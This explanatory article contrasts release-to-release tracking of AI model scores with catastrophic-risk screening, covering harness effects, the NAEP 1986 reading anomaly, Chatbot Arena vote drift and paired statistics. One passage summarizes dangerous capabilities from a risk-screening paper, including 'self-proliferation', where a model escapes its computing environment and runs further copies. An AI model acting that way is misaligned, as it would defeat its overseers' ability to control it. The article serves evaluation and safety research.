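# Tracking AI models from release to release: what evaluations show beyond catastrophic-risk screening

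## How tracking releases differs from screening for danger

Release tracking measures how the performance of AI models changes from one published version to the next. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers release new versions every few months and run many tests on each one. In AI safety, the best-known purpose of this testing is screening, which means finding out whether a new model can do something so dangerous that its developer should hold it back or guard it more closely. The same tests can also show how much better or worse the new model is than the last one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, mention that this information can support basic research on AI, help people prepare for its effects on society and give policy debates a shared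 basis.

### The basic terms

A *release* is a version of a model that its developer makes available, ideally under a name that identifies that exact version. Anthropic used to include dates in the names of its Claude models, so claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is the snapshot of 29 September 2025. Newer names have no date, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each still refers to one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

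An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's chat-latest is one, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots for it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Someone who tested chat-latest in July and someone who tested it in September therefore tested different models under the same name.

Even when models have fixed names, it can be unclear what counts as one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A gap between their scores on a hacking test would therefore probably reflect the safeguards rather than a difference in skill.

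An *item* is a single question or task in a test, such as a chemistry problem or a bug to fix in a program. An *evaluation suite*, often called a "benchmark", is a set of items with fixed rules for running and scoring them. The *protocol* is everything about a test run except the model and the items. It includes the prompt, the grader that marks the answers, and the *harness*, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It also includes the *inference budget*, which is the amount of tokens (fragments of words), time, attempts or money that the model may use on an item.

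The *score* is the final number, usually the percentage of items that the model got right. If a model has five attempts at each item and needs only one success for credit, it will tend to score higher than if the evaluator averages the five attempts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, points out that this choice changes what the score measures. Both usage and practice vary between organisations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

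### What makes a test a screen

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the case for screening. They were concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, helping to build weapons, and "self-proliferation", which covers a model's ability to break out of its computing environment, earn money and run further AI systems on rented computers.

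Their rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues aims its developer never intended. They also want separate tests of whether a model is inclined to do harm, which they expect to be harder to build. If the results are bad, the developer should delay or pause the training run, withhold or restrict the release, or tighten security around the weights.

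A screen for danger needs a named capability, a level of that capability, and a decision that depends on the result. Shevlane and colleagues discuss thresholds but do not specify them, leaving companies to set them. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if the stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed no further safeguards.

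Thresholds have since become less closely tied to consequences. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds, but many of the accompanying safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry that the company does not promise to follow alone.

Release tracking estimates either a difference (this release scores 9 points above the last) or a rate (the best models gain a certain number of points a year). It needs no danger line and no decision. Let sₖ be the score of the kth release on one suite under one protocol, and let L be the danger line. Screening checks whether sₖ ≥ L, while tracking computes sₖ − sₖ₋₁ or divides that difference by the time between the two releases.

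### Four releases and a danger line

Suppose a developer releases four models, A to D, six months apart, and an evaluator runs all four on a test suite where a score of 70 marks the danger threshold. The numbers are invented.

| Release | Score | Distance to the line | Screening result | Gain over previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | not reached | – |
| B | 35 | 35 | not reached | 15 |
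| C | 52 | 18 | not reached | 17 |
| D | 61 | 9 | not reached | 9 |

The screener gets the same answer for all four models, although A was far from the line and D is close to it. A sensible screener would add a safety margin, which is presumably the point of "sufficiently far" in Anthropic's older rule. But a margin only moves the line and doesn't show how fast the models are approaching it.

The tracker sees a rise that has slowed, but the evidence for this is weak because the gain went up before it went down, so only the latest step shows a slowdown. The finding also depends on the release dates. If D had come out three months after C instead of six, the same scores would show progress speeding up, with gains of 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 points per month. Even if progress has slowed, one more gain of 9 would put the next release exactly on the line at 70. The tracker also can't tell from this column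 why 70 matters, or whether a model that scores 61 can already hurt somebody.

The two uses also suffer from different mistakes. Imagine that the evaluator's prompt suits none of these models and costs each of them 12 points. With a good prompt they would have scored 32, 47, 64 and 73. D was over the line, and the developer released it without the safeguards it called for. For the screener this is the worst thing that can happen. The tracker hardly notices, since the gains are still 15, 17 and 9. (A loss of exactly 12 points each time is a convenience. A real prompt would hurt some models more than others, and then the differences would go wrong too.)

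In another hypothetical case, the prompt is good throughout, but a better harness introduced between C and D raises D's score by 12 points. The screener is right to use the new harness because it shows more accurately what D can do. But D would have scored 49 in the old harness, 3 points below C, so the tracker reports a 9-point gain for a model that got worse.

The two jobs therefore need different protocols. Screeners put a lot of work into *elicitation*, which means getting a model's best performance, and may tailor the prompt and tools to each model. Trackers mostly want to keep test conditions constant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the grading the same in every comparison, but to choose how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on their purpose. It also suggests using average accuracy to measure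 typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

In screening for danger, a miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm causes delay and unnecessary safeguards, while a miss may release a dangerous model to the public under what Shevlane and colleagues call a false sense of security. Screeners therefore have good reason to err on the side of alarm. People who track releases have no such reason to lean either way, because a business can be misled as much by an imaginary gain that makes it switch to a new release as by an imaginary loss that makes it keep the old one.

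### Rankings, service faults and checkpoints

Release tracking is easy to confuse with several other kinds of testing. The most familiar is the leaderboard, which ranks many models on a single date. Suppose that C scored 52 when its closest competitor scored 50, and that the same developer's later model, D, scores 61 when the competitor's next version scores 66. The developer's score has risen by nine points, but its rank has fallen from first to second. A rank also hides the size of a lead, since first place can mean a lead of one point or twenty. Release tracking compares scores over time, either for one developer's models or for the best model from any developer at each date.

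Another task is watching a deployed service for faults. A provider can change how a model behaves without releasing anything. Anthropic warns its customers that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but that updates to the surrounding systems, including the safety classifiers and the software that routes requests, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It recommended that customers who work with images rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested GPT-6 Sol on images before the fix and later compared that score with a newer model's would have counted the fix as an improvement in the newer model. An engineer monitoring a service hopes to see no change, because the service is supposed to be running the same release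 as last week.

Developers also compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. Shevlane and colleagues suggest running danger tests at regular intervals during a training run, so that the developer can stop the run if the results are bad. Checkpoints from one run normally share a design and much of their training data, so differences between them come largely from more training. Two releases can differ in size, data, fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and safeguards at the same time, and outsiders can rarely tell which caused a change in score.

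Releases have the advantage that outsiders can test them and people actually use them. A checkpoint and the finished product can each be a poor guide to the other. Shevlane and colleagues caution that results from the end of development may reveal little about the underlying model, especially after fine-tuning for safety.

### When one use turns into the other

Screening and tracking differ in how evaluators use the scores, so the same test suite can serve both. For example, an evaluator might run a suite on every release for two years to screen for hacking ability, and a colleague could then plot those scores as a trend. Shevlane and colleagues wanted suites to serve both uses, and asked for danger tests with a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, a numerical score, so that researchers could follow models as they approach a threshold.

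Screeners have good reasons to change their methods between models, but those changes can make a chart of the results unreliable. Looking back in October 2024 on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which it makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best. The company had also replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy. It judged the new tasks to be stronger evidence, and for screening they may well have been. But comparing results on the old tasks with results on the new ones, or runs without chain-of-thought with runs that used it, would mix improvements in the models with changes in how they were tested.

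There may also be no detailed results to plot. Shevlane and colleagues worried that sharing them could tip off competitors and speed up a race. As one option, they proposed that developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain high thresholds, and share more at deployment. That's a reasonable precaution when screening for danger, but it removes nearly all the information a tracker needs and would leave four identical entries in the invented example.

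Tracking and screening are harder to separate when a danger threshold is defined partly by the rate of progress, as in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. The threshold concerns the automation of AI research, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to progress at double the baseline rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The new pace must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

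Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic's illustration starts from a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year rather than 18-fold. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in April, after readers noted that the earlier text could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. That threshold would be much easier to meet, since researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make the field move twice as fast.

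This is still screening by the definitions above, because the policy attaches safeguards to the result. But the test measures a rate, which Anthropic can't estimate without comparable results across generations, so it has the same weaknesses as tracking. A constant loss of 12 points no longer matters much, but a new harness could set off a false alarm, or inflate the baseline and hide a real acceleration, depending on when it is introduced.

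An ordinary percentage score would also reach its maximum of 100. Releases A to D gained about 14 points per half-year on average. At double that pace, the next release would score about 88 and the one after it would need to score 115.

Even a perfect record of scores would not show whether automation caused an acceleration, since larger teams and more computing power also speed up progress. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Measuring the rate of progress would remove some of that subjectivity, but deciding how much of an acceleration is due to automation would probably bring much of it back.

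## When a difference in score is a difference between models

The gap between two releases' scores shows how the models differ only if the rest of the test stayed the same. Write S(m, c) for the score of model m under conditions c, where the conditions are the items and the protocol together. Suppose an evaluator tested the old release under conditions c₁ and the new release, a year later, under conditions c₂. The difference in score then has two parts:

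S(new, c₂) − S(old, c₁) = [S(new, c₂) − S(old, c₂)] + [S(old, c₂) − S(old, c₁)]

When the test conditions change between releases, the difference in score has two parts. One is the difference between the two models under the new conditions. The other is how much the change in conditions moved the old release's score. To separate them, the evaluator has to run the old release again under the new conditions.

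### What to hold constant

A fair comparison keeps these the same for both releases:

- The items. If an evaluator swaps hard questions for easier ones, every model seems to improve. Repairing questions that have wrong answer keys can have the same effect. Order and surroundings matter too, since a question may be harder at the end of a long test than at the start.
- The prompt and the harness. An instruction to reason before answering can look like progress if only the new release gets it. A harness that deletes old messages to save space can look like decline if the new release relies on those messages more than its predecessor did.
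- The inference budget. Extra attempts or tokens usually raise a score. A fixed time limit can lower the score of a new release that thinks for longer than the old one and runs out of time.
- The grader. This may be a program, a person or another language model, and a more lenient one makes any model look better. If the grader is itself a model behind an alias, it can change without the evaluator noticing.
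- The version that answered. Under an alias, the "old release" that an evaluator reruns may no longer be the old one. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, for example, found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than it had in March. The exact name of the snapshot belongs in the record, along with the date of the test and any settings the customer can choose.

### The reading scores of 1986

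The best-known case of a change in a test looking like a change in the people tested comes from American schools. In the 1980s, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tested about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that reading performance seemed to drop substantially between 1984 and 1986 among the 9- and 17-year-olds, while the 13-year-olds improved slightly.

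*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found this unbelievable and argued that everybody would have noticed a real fall of that size. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, and so did the results in other subjects. Test publishers and state officials told NAEP that their own reading tests showed no similar decline. The staff looked for errors in the sampling and the statistics, and for a change in the types of questions. They also considered whether it mattered that some pupils had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded, but Lapointe called all of these explanations blind alleys.

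The test had changed in several ways at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described a plan to replace testing at three points in the school year with a single period in the spring. A panel appointed by the Education Department found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and included more questions about the pupils' backgrounds. The panel suspected that such changes had especially hurt weaker readers, because the gap between low and high scorers was much wider than in 1984.

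The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been too high. Stricter graduation rules in 1983 may have led more weak pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who stayed. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed with the rest. She believed the fall was real and that schools had caused it by teaching less phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

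More analysis of the old data was unlikely to settle this, so NAEP ran an experiment. During the 1988 assessment, it gave pupils both the 1984 test and the 1986 test. Because it gave both tests in the same year, a difference between the results can't come from a change in how well American children read. It corresponds to the second bracket in the equation above.

The analysis appeared in Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, it attributed the large declines mainly to the different context in which NAEP asked the 1984 questions in 1986. Apart from this effect, scores dipped slightly at all three ages in 1986 and returned to the 1984 level by 1988. The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that a new item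 count towards the long-term trend only after NAEP had used it in two consecutive assessments.

The explanation is probably right but incomplete. The report described its own results as "not fully understood", and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 scores out of its trend. A small part of the decline may have been real, as Chall believed. But her explanation is hard to reconcile with the recovery, because schools would have had to reverse how they taught reading within two years.

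The same questions can give such different results because a pupil's chance of a right answer depends partly on the question's position, the material around it and the time available. *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, explains that the statistical model behind NAEP scores assumes that only the pupil's ability and the properties of the question matter. These small effects are always present, but they become a problem when the change being measured is also small.

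A test that never changes, as the rule requires, goes out of date. According to Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016), NAEP's governing board left science out of the long-term series in 2004 because the content was seriously out of date and nobody was sure how to replace it with comparable material. For reading and mathematics, NAEP updated the procedures but ran the old and new versions in parallel in 2003–04. The results differed by just a few points, and NAEP reported both on the existing scale. Evaluators can therefore change a measure, provided they run the old and new versions side by side at least once.

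Evaluators of AI models have an advantage over NAEP, which had to compare different children because the nine-year-olds of 1984 were eleven by 1986. Evaluators can run last year's model on this year's test as long as the model is still available.

### Unchanged models and stricter voters

Old models are especially useful for checking human graders, whose standards can drift. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote that one answer is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that were not supposed to change.

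They assume that a voter rejects both answers when the voter judges each to be below the lowest quality they will accept. If the two models stay the same and the share of rejections rises, then either the voter has changed, by raising that minimum or noticing more faults, or something outside the voter has made the answers worse.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. People who joined the site later were also stricter from their first recorded vote.

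The pattern was different for votes on which answer was better. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way over seven months. It had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes and mostly early models. A ranking based on these votes can therefore stay fairly stable while voters' standards for an acceptable answer change a lot.

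The rejection rate did not reflect the progress models made between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning, counting ties as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

All of this depends on whether the models stayed the same. Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 models on the site by name. They kept 33 dated snapshots and 73 models with published weights, and excluded 23 aliases and other names that might have pointed to a changing model. This addresses changes to the weights, but a provider can still serve fixed weights with a new hidden instruction, different settings for generating text or a lower limit on answer length.

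The vote data included the length of every answer, so the researchers looked for models whose answers had grown or shrunk over time. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed a strict test of stability. Claude 3 Opus's answers, for instance, became about 3% shorter each month. Rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month for pairs in which both models passed, and by 0.97 points a month for pairs of stable dated snapshots.

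These figures are well below 1.71. The stable pairs cover different models and months, so the gap doesn't show that changes in service caused the rest of the rise, though they may have caused some of it. Length is a limited check because a provider could make answers worse without making them shorter. The rise of 2.12 points a month among models with published weights is reassuring about the weights themselves, but whoever runs the models still chooses the settings.

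Harder prompts are another possible cause. The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with no follow-up, so measured difficulty explains only part of it. The researchers had labels for the prompts but not the text, and people may have asked for more in ways the labels missed.

For tracking releases, the exact cause matters less than whether it affects all models alike. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with many votes. Taken separately, 17 seemed to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they then estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This correction works whether voters became pickier or prompts became harder, as long as the old models used as the fixed point were subject to the same change.

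### Two scores for one model on one day

Changing the harness can affect a score much more than voters' standards did. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score on the same non-public games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

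With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long history to make room for more. OpenAI designed both features for its own models. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much the model thinks before it acts.

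| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $1,000s, Standard | Cost in $1,000s, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The effort setting barely affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. Two evaluators who both used the Standard harness could therefore report scores 45 points apart. Using the same effort setting doesn't keep the budget constant either. With the Standard harness, the highest of the six settings was the cheapest and "none" was the most expensive.

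ARC Prize compares developers only on the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter differs by design between developers, so a gap between two developers' scores on it would reflect the quality of both their models and the memory features around them. ARC Prize reports the two results separately and names the harness beside each.

Even so, people soon compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW, a technology news site, admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. But the two scores came from different harnesses, with Sol's coming from the Standard harness. Of the apparent gain of 92.1 points, 54.9 are the difference between the two models on the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 are the difference between Astra's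 scores on the two harnesses.

The models' testing budgets may also have differed. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, yet every run in the table cost more than $17,000. If Sol ran within the limit and Astra did not, part of the 54.9-point difference could reflect Astra's larger budget.

### When the old harness handicaps the new model

OpenAI had objected to the official harness several weeks before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, and the model began to lose its earliest moves.

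The researchers built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens, so the improvement didn't come from letting it write more. The result calls for some caution because OpenAI ran the test itself and sells the service that has these settings, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

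OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about what counts as part of the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so it thinks a harness that removes the reasoning tests a damaged version of the model. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general, human-level ability should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, using whatever notes it decides to keep. It therefore considers needing special memory features a weakness that the test should reveal.

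This complicates the advice to keep the harness constant. The invented releases C and D from earlier scored 52 and 49 in the old harness, and D scored 61 in the new one, but C's score in the new harness is missing.

If C scores 64 there, the new harness adds 12 points to both releases, and D is 3 points worse whichever harness the evaluator picks. But suppose that D depends on a memory feature that only the new harness has, and that C can barely use it:

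| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Release C | 52 | 53 |
| Release D | 49 | 61 |

Now D is 3 points worse in the old harness and 8 points better in the new one. Both comparisons hold the harness constant, and both are correct. A more careful test would not find a single difference between the models, because the difference depends on the harness.

An evaluator can still choose between two well-defined quantities. The first is the difference under equal conditions, which for a given harness h is S(D, h) − S(C, h). It measures how the score changes if someone replaces C with D and leaves everything else alone. A company whose software works like the old harness should expect to lose 3 points by switching to D, at least until it rewrites the software.

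The best-effort difference is the new model's highest score in any harness minus the old model's highest score in any harness, here 61 − 53 = 8. It measures how much more people can get out of the new model than the old one if they set up each as well as they know how. That is closer to what an economist would want to know about the effect of a release.

Best effort is harder to measure fairly. Nobody knows a model's best possible score, only the best that anyone has found so far, and developers have more reason to tune a harness for their newest release than for one they are about to retire. If engineers spend a month on D and an afternoon on C, some of the 8 points will come from the extra work. An evaluator can reduce this bias by trying the same set of harnesses on both releases, with the same budget and roughly the same hours of tuning. The evaluator also has to try C with harnesses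 that appeared after its release, or D will get credit for software improvements that would have helped C too.

Under equal conditions on the Standard harness, Sol and Astra differ by the 54.9 points already mentioned. Calculating a best-effort difference would require Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same non-public games. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol on the public games, which would put the gain at about 62 points. This figure is rough because the public games are different items, and Sol had also scored higher on them with the official harness. Astra's 99.9% also left almost no room for a higher score, so the test could not have registered a much larger gain.

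## Comparing two releases item by item

An evaluator can hold the whole test constant and still be wrong about which release is better, because a small gap in scores may be luck. The two totals also don't show which items had different results, so someone who relies on the old release for a particular job can't tell from a higher total whether the new one can still do it.

Suppose an old release gets 360 of 500 items right and a new one gets 375, with one attempt at each item.

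| | New release right | New release wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release right | 335 | 25 | 360 |
| Old release wrong | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

The score rises from 72% to 75%. The new release got 40 items right that the old one missed, but missed 25 that the old one got right.

### How much of the gain could be luck

The standard error of a result is roughly how much it would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with 500 other items of the same kind. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good releases would differ that much by chance about one time in twenty.

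An evaluator who has only the two totals must treat the runs as independent. When an item is either right or wrong, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.75 × 0.25/500) ≈ 0.028

That is 2.8 points, and the gain of 3 points is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

But both releases answered the same questions, and the questions that were easy for one were mostly easy for the other. If the suite happens to contain many easy items, both scores go up and the difference between them hardly moves. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking at the change on each item, which is +1 for the 40 gained items, −1 for the 25 lost ones and 0 for the other 435. The average change is 0.03 and the average squared change is 65/500 = 0.13, so the standard error is

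√((0.13 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.016

At 1.6 points, this is much smaller, and the gain is now 1.87 standard errors from zero. That still falls short of 1.96.

The same totals, 72% and 75%, could have come from very different tables, and readers who see only the totals can't tell which. If the new release had gained 15 items and lost none, the paired standard error would be 0.8 points and the gain would be almost 4 standard errors from zero. If it had gained 100 and lost 85, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the result would be about as weak as in the independent comparison.

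These formulas are old, but AI developers rarely used them when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended them. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, complained that the usual practice was to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was statistically significant. He gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on each of two tests, and Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on a third, a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought leads on more tests. One of Dreadnought's leads is on a programming test with only 164 questions.

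### Repeated runs and related items

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same release can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose the evaluator runs the old release a second time, and it loses 15 items and gains 15 others. The total is still 360, but 30 items have flipped without any upgrade. Some of the 25 items that the new release "lost" probably flipped for the same reason.

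The evaluator can use this second run to separate run-to-run noise from the uncertainty due to the choice of items. The 30 flips give a noise variance of 30/500 = 0.06 per item. If the new release varies as much between runs, then about 0.06 of the paired variance of 0.129 is noise, and the remaining 0.069 reflects real differences in which items each release can do. Averaging ten runs of each release would reduce the noise from 0.06 to 0.006 and the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.2. If the gain stayed at 3 points, it would then be statistically significant. Even a thousand runs wouldn't bring the standard error much below 1.2, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of items.

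Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a lower temperature, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one that it always gets right, and a question at 40% one that it always gets wrong. The noise then becomes part of the difference between items, where more runs can't reduce it. The evaluator is also testing the model at a setting its users may not use.

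Related items can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the 500 items are five questions on each of 100 passages, and a release gets all five right if it understands the passage and all five wrong if it doesn't. The evaluator then has 100 independent observations instead of 500, and the standard error rises from 1.6 points to 3.6. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which increases with how strongly the results within a group move together. When Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of the score rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

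### The smallest change a suite can detect

An evaluator should calculate before the test how small a change it could detect. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which requires the change to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96, plus 0.84 for the 80%). With a standard error of 1.6 points, the example suite can reliably detect changes of about 4.5 points or more. It would miss a real gain of 3 points slightly more than half the time, so a finding of no significant difference does not show that the two releases perform equally well.

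To detect a 3-point gain 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,130 items with pairing and 3,400 without it. Miller gets 969 in his own example and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. His arithmetic contains an error, and the assumptions he states, including a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, give about 730. But the example also omits noise between runs. Including it would raise the number well above 1,000 if each model answered each question only once, so his suggested minimum is probably too low.

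### Accuracy on these items and on this kind of task

So far the question has been how the two releases would compare on other items of the same kind. Someone might instead want to know which release is better on exactly these 500 items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar items "generalized accuracy".

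In the worked example, the choice of items adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so the standard error reflects only the noise between runs. It is √(0.06/500), or 1.1 points, which puts the gain of 3 points 2.7 standard errors from zero. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the new release is better on these 500 items but still lack good evidence that it is better at this kind of task. NIST's announcement of the report describes tests of 22 real models in which some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

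Most people who read a benchmark score want generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of questions that the test items represent. A company that processes the same 500 forms every month is an exception, because it only needs accuracy on those forms. Estimating generalized accuracy depends on treating the items as a random sample from the larger population, but test writers seldom draw them that way. They write the questions they can think of, or the ones last year's models got wrong.

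Keller and colleagues also recommend mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. These give narrower margins of error if their extra assumptions hold. They also show where a test is noisy. AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, word problems about small tables and questions about whether logical statements are valid. A model tended to do equally well each time it saw a given table problem but was less consistent on the logic questions, so losing a single logic item is weaker evidence that a new release has got worse.

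### Regressions behind a rising score

A regression is an item that an earlier release handled correctly and a later one fails. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls regressions in image classifiers "negative flips". *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses "positive flips" for items that only the new model gets right. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. For example, if 8% of items are positive flips and 5% are negative flips, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points.

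The 25 regressions are 5% of all items but 6.9% of the 360 that the old release got right. For a user who only uses the model for tasks the old release could do, 6.9% is the relevant figure.

Developers can reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the examples the old classifier had got right, so that the new one would agree with it on those examples without copying its mistakes. Customers of a language model can't retrain it, so they can only look for regressions after release.

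Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, looked for them in models that grade search results. Each model rated how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and a rating counted as correct if it matched the one a human assessor had given. The researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed only the release. Their UMBRELA prompt asks for a rating directly. Their EXAM prompt has the model judge how well the passage answers a list of questions about the query, and the rating follows from those judgments. The upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini went very differently under the two prompts:

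| Prompt | Correct, 2019 queries | Correct, 2020 queries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| EXAM | 39.0% → 45.1% | 50.4% → 51.4% | 11.5% |

The 28.0% that Yu and colleagues report must be a share of all the ratings, although they describe it as a share of the older model's correct ratings. Losing 28% of the correct ratings would lower the score by at most 17 points, but the score fell by 20 to 22. A 28.0% share of all the ratings means that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of those that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

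In the EXAM row, the score rose on both sets of queries even though more than a tenth of all ratings went from right to wrong, so anyone watching only totals would miss the regressions. Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, regressions under UMBRELA were 2.3% of all ratings, or about 5% of the correct ones. Repeated runs of the Gemini models gave almost identical totals, so noise can't explain large changes in the score, but individual ratings could still flip between runs without changing the total much.

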